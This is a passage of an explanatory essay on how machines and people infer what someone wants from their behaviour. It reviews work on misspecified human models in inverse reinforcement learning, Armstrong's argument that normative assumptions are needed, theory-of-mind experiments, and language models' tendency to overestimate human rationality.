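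The other assumption is that people plan the same way outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues call their version of it strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. It is also hard to check, because an observer outside the laboratory sees only the behavior that a person's planning and wants produce together, so a change in how someone plans can be mistaken for a change in what they want. Still, both assumptions are narrower than a general theory of human rationality, and they are believable in some settings. For example, someone playing a simple game for money probably wants to win.

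### How much damage does a wrong model do?

No model of people will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about how errors in the model affect the inferred wants.

An arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose a pilot can set her throttle anywhere in a continuous range, and an observer sees her use one particular setting. Hong and colleagues construct a pilot who, under certain reward functions, is far more likely than the model predicts to use settings in a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval is so narrow that her behavior barely differs from the model overall, but the observer's only evidence falls inside it. The squared error in the inferred reward can then exceed half of its largest possible value.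 The example is contrived, because the pilot has to depart from the model exactly around the setting the observer happens to see.

The encouraging result assumes that choices respond smoothly to wants, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between person and model,

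where c is larger when choices discriminate more sharply between similar reward functions, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving the model's error halves this bound. Because the bound is on the squared error, researchers must cut the model's error to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error in the reward itself. The condition can also fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it does.

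Hong and colleagues tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the observer located the pad, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the pad's inferred position.

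This supports the hope that better psychology leads to better inferences, but only once the basic ambiguity is resolved. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one true reward function, and they explicitly set the question of ambiguity aside. Their bound also compares the person and the model at the person's true reward function, so checking that the difference is small requires already knowing what the person wants. The researchers knew this in Lunar Lander because they had placed the landing pad.

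Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, are less optimistic. They ask whether an observer with a wrong model still infers a reward function under which the same behaviour is best, or all behaviours rank in the same order. The noisy-rationality model is robust to moderate errors of some kinds, but none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world. Hong and colleagues studied both errors and found that the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model.

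The two findings are compatible because they measure different things, as the coin flip shows. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the bet is worth 55 − 50λ, which is zero at λ = 1.1. An observer who infers 1.05 when the truth is 1.15 has made only a small error, but will wrongly advise her to take the bet. The inference has failed by Skalse and Abate's standard but nearly succeeded by that of Hong and colleagues, and the wrong advice leaves her only 2.50 worse off.

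An observer with an accurate model of someone's biases can even learn more about her preferences than if she were perfectly rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person near a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't learn which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more.

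### Models of forgetting and bias

Recent work fits models of particular human limits. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who forget. Each had to look at an object in a side room, remember it and walk to the matching end of a corridor. Those with perfect memory glanced at the object and left. Those with a 40% chance of forgetting at each step stayed to look several times, those with a 70% chance went back to check, and those with no memory guessed. A program estimated the chance of forgetting from the movements alone, and its error fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant using these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones and tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

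This kind of help would be useful, and it shows that an observer who knows the goal can quickly measure a mental limit. But the program was given everyone's goal and the form their forgetting took, so it never had to account for the possibility that someone might go back to the side room because she liked it there.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for bias when the wants are unknown. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a program learns a reward function from their choices. The usual method assumes noisy rationality, with the same amount of noise in every comparison. Horter and colleagues have another language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give less weight to the choices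 more likely to be biased. In their tests, they deliberately made biased training choices outnumber unbiased ones, often three to one, and models trained with the correction still picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way.

The judgement about what counts as a mistake now comes from the language model and the people who wrote the test questions. For one of the two datasets, the researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, to catch cases where the judge had swapped the biased and unbiased answers. Many of the questions have a clear right answer. In the best-known one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. Probability theory shows that this answer is wrong, but it can't determine how much a person should mind losing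 $100. To judge the woman who refused the coin flip, a language model would have to rely on what people usually think of someone who turns down such a bet.

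## Can the way people read each other supply the missing assumption?

People constantly judge each other's choices, and their judgements may contain the assumption that machines lack. Because people agree so often, Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people share normative assumptions. Their theorem implies that people did not learn these assumptions by watching behaviour, but perhaps a machine could copy the assumptions.

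People share assumptions about what others want as well as about the mistakes they make. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having met the cousin. Most of us would agree, because we assume that strangers want to stay healthy and unhurt. An observer who assumes this can rule out many of the bizarre reward functions that fit a person's behaviour.

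### Armstrong's plan to extract the assumptions

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet either because she trusts the odds and wants the money, or because she trusts his confidence and wants him to win. Her other behaviour could help us tell which, such as how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But in a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that these clues help only because we already assume a great deal about how people work. The theorem allows for an Alice who wants love but acts in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would, and we rule her out only because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

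Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes to extract the assumptions people use to read each other, apply them to anyone's behaviour, and then resolve the contradictions in the results. The same assumptions would work for everybody, whereas a machine that learns one person's values learns little about the next person's. He also argues that these assumptions are part of the definition of human values. On his view, there are facts about how people model each other's values, but no values out in the world for a machine to find.

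One commenter on the post objected that the method people use to infer wants is as hidden as the wants themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting the method would be no easier, but he didn't think it was impossible. He hoped that neuroscience could eventually identify the mental models in which people label outcomes as better or worse. Another commenter suggested that people understand each other by simulating each other, so they assume only that other people are human like them. That assumption would be little use to a machine with a different kind of mind.

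Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes how the plan could succeed or fail. In the optimistic case, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the machine generalizes from them well enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic case, the human ability to interpret others is so intertwined with the rest of the brain that a machine would already need that ability to identify it.

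A few labels might not be enough. Armstrong considers anchoring, for example, formally very close to a taste. If someone offers more for a bar of chocolate after hearing the number 60, she may be biased, or she may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard. Records of everyone else's behaviour wouldn't settle which, since the theorem applies to all of humanity's behaviour taken together.

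### How people infer what others want

Psychologists can study these assumptions without opening the brain, by asking people what they think someone wants and fitting models to their answers. The ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others is called theory of mind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model it as planning in reverse. Their observer knows roughly how a person would act to reach each possible goal, and works back from actions to goals with Bayes' rule:

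P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Baker and colleagues used animated figures moving through simple mazes. In their model, every step carries a small penalty, so the figure tends to take short routes but sometimes strays. Suppose the figure is equally likely to want object A or object B, and turns left 90% of the time when it wants A and 20% of the time when it wants B. Seeing it turn left then raises the probability that it wants A to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%.

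People also infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they make to reach it. Even ten-month-old infants do this, according to work that Ho and Griffiths cite. Such findings led psychologists to propose that common sense contains a "naïve utility calculus", in which we assume that others weigh rewards against costs.

Jern and colleagues tested this idea in a 2017 experiment, which *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses. Participants ranked 47 choices between groups of items by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. The items were candies in one version and electric shocks in the other.

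Suppose candy X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the chooser, and every other candy is worth 1. If a rational observer assumes she is noisily rational, seeing her take X over one other candy should raise the probability that X is worth 3 to about 64%. Seeing her take it over two others together should raise it to 73%. With shocks, the order reverses. If X is equally likely to be worth −1 or −3 and every other shock is worth −1, choosing X over one other shock makes it 81% likely that X is a mild one. Choosing it over two together makes this only 73% likely, because avoiding a second shock is also a reason to choose X.

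People's rankings followed this logic closely. For candies, the rankings from the two best rational models both had a correlation of 0.98 with participants' rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93.

The observers in this experiment already knew that candies are pleasant and shocks are not. Someone who assumed the opposite would draw different conclusions from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal relies on the freedom to make either assumption. Human observers rule out the reversal without noticing that they have assumed anything.

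### Mistakes that observers recognise

Evans and colleagues built models that infer someone's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked whether human observers make similar allowances. In their model, the observer assumes that a person may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something she didn't intend.

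In their first experiment, 18 people watched animations of a figure trying to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one animation, the figure uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it would never reach it. A noisy-rationality model shifted towards the yellow gem instead, because that was the only one the figure could still reach without a key.

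In the second experiment, 27 people watched a figure stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", they understood that it was trying to spell "pear". The noisy-rationality model favoured words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The model that allowed for mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, higher than the alternatives in both. But the noisy rationality model did slightly better when the figure in the maze only took a few false steps, the kind of error that model was built to handle.

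Participants were much better at inferring goals than at explaining errors. In the block task, 70% noticed a mistake when there was one, but they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. Anyone who wants to extract people's assumptions should therefore fit models to their judgements, not just ask them what they assume.

These experiments also left out the hardest part of the problem. Alanqary and colleagues gave participants a short list of possible goals that didn't include getting stuck at a door, so when the figure got stuck, participants could only interpret it as a mistake.

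Gates and colleagues (2021), whose work Ho and Griffiths cite, found that people infer preferences from how long someone takes to decide as well as from what she picks. Someone who chooses tea over coffee instantly probably likes tea much more, while someone who hesitates probably likes the two about equally. But this inference assumes that people hesitate because they are weighing the options, and a machine would need the same assumption to make it.

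### Showing and doing

People know that others interpret their behaviour, and they can change it to help. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2016 experiment by Ho and other colleagues in which participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Some colours were safe and others lost them 2 points. Participants were told which colours were safe, but a program had to infer this from their routes. The researchers asked some participants only to do the task, and others also to show an observer how the points worked.

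A standard inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the rewards better from the second group, who were teaching. Someone who is just heading for the goal may never touch an orange tile, which leaves the observer unsure whether orange is safe, but a teacher can walk across one on purpose to show that it is.

Feedback from people has to be interpreted in a similar way. In a study that Ho and Griffiths describe, people gave points to a simulated learner. They rewarded a beginner generously for a moderately good step, but gave an expert few points for the same step, or even took points away, because an expert should have known better. A machine that treated the points as a direct measure of the step's value would conclude that the value had changed.

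The assumption that a person is trying to be understood is therefore useful, and more specific than the assumption that they are rational, but it also has to be true. Alice may be trying to hide her motives from Bob, so someone who assumed she was playing her hand to reveal them would be easy to fool.

### When observers expect too much rationality

Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption that people are rational "turns out to be false", but they also report that people interpret each other as maximizing utility. The two kinds of model in their review can therefore lead to different conclusions. Under prospect theory, the woman who refused the coin flip may or may not have made a mistake, but an observer who assumes she maximizes utility must conclude that losing $100 really is bad enough for her to justify refusing.

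Liu and colleagues measured how far this assumption is from the truth by asking language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff. The correlation for people's real choices was 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what humans had done.

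The same models were much better at imitating how people interpret choices. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 on the candy task and 0.87 on the shock task. Liu and colleagues had reworded and shuffled the material, so remembering the original experiment would have helped little.

This is encouraging for Armstrong's plan, because a machine seems to have learned people's way of reading simple choices from ordinary training. But it also seems to have learned to overestimate rationality as they do. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so they couldn't directly compare people's overestimate with the machine's. They cite a 2006 study in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves.

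The language models in that work date from 2024. Reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) still maximized expected gains unless instructed otherwise, and the models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) chose consistently with maximizing utility but weighed the features of options differently from people. These results concern the models' own choices, and a model that chooses rationally could still correctly predict that people won't.

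People can overrate each other's rationality and still understand "paer", probably because a misspelling is easy to see, while an ordinary choice between candies doesn't look wrong. Observers seem to assume that people are competent until their behaviour shows otherwise. If so, observers will be least reliable at recognising biases that produce no obvious mistakes, such as a tendency to overweight losses.

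Ho and Griffiths suggest a remedy they call inverse resource rationality. People may understand that others have limited time and attention, and interpret them as doing their best within those limits. The work on response times and short-sighted planning suggests that they do, and researchers have begun to use such ideas in inverse reinforcement learning. Ho and Griffiths add that further progress depends on better forward models, especially of planning.

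If people read each other this way, a machine could copy them and make fewer errors. If they don't, a machine that used inverse resource rationality would correct human judgement instead of copying it, and its designers would need another reason to trust the correction.

### Whose reading counts?

Observers don't always agree. The 1984 study of Americans and Indians attributed their different explanations to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in information or experience. Giving both groups more facts would not necessarily make them agree.

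People within one culture disagree too, as Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 with the Allais paradox. In a standard version, you first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million first and the 10% chance of $5 million second, which violates expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

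Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are not fully aware of their own biases. This makes it hard to let each person decide what counts as her own mistake. A machine that asked the smoker on two different days might get two different answers, and would need a rule for choosing between them.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. The smoker may smoke and still disapprove of a machine that hands her cigarettes. If her wants are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Martin thought this could reduce the number of assumptions a machine needs, though not to zero. Someone still has to decide whether the bias is in the action or the approval, and approval can be biased when, for instance, people endorse what sounds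 respectable.

Even complete agreement among observers would not show that they are right about what a person wants. If everyone in a village believed that a young woman who turns down a good marriage doesn't know her own mind, a psychologist could describe that belief perfectly, and a machine that adopted it would help to marry her off. Experiments on observers can show how people attribute wants, but treating those attributions as correct is a normative assumption that no such experiment can establish.

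Armstrong tries to close this gap by claiming that shared attributions partly define human values. If the village's judgement helps to define what the woman wants, it can't be wrong in the ordinary way. But people expect their own attributions to be corrected, and say things like "I thought you wanted to come, but you didn't". One commenter rejected any machine that would act on someone's supposed values merely because his current model implied them, since he might be misinformed or confused. Armstrong shared the worry about ruling out moral improvement, and wanted to include people's preferences about their own preferences. That helps the woman if she has thought about whose opinion should count, but a machine still has to decide how much weight to give her view against the village's.

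Observers can agree on what someone wants and what she is mistaken about, and still not know what a machine should do. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because she falsely believes that it hardly affects her health. Everyone can see that she wants a cigarette and that she wouldn't want it if she knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help her get the cigarette.
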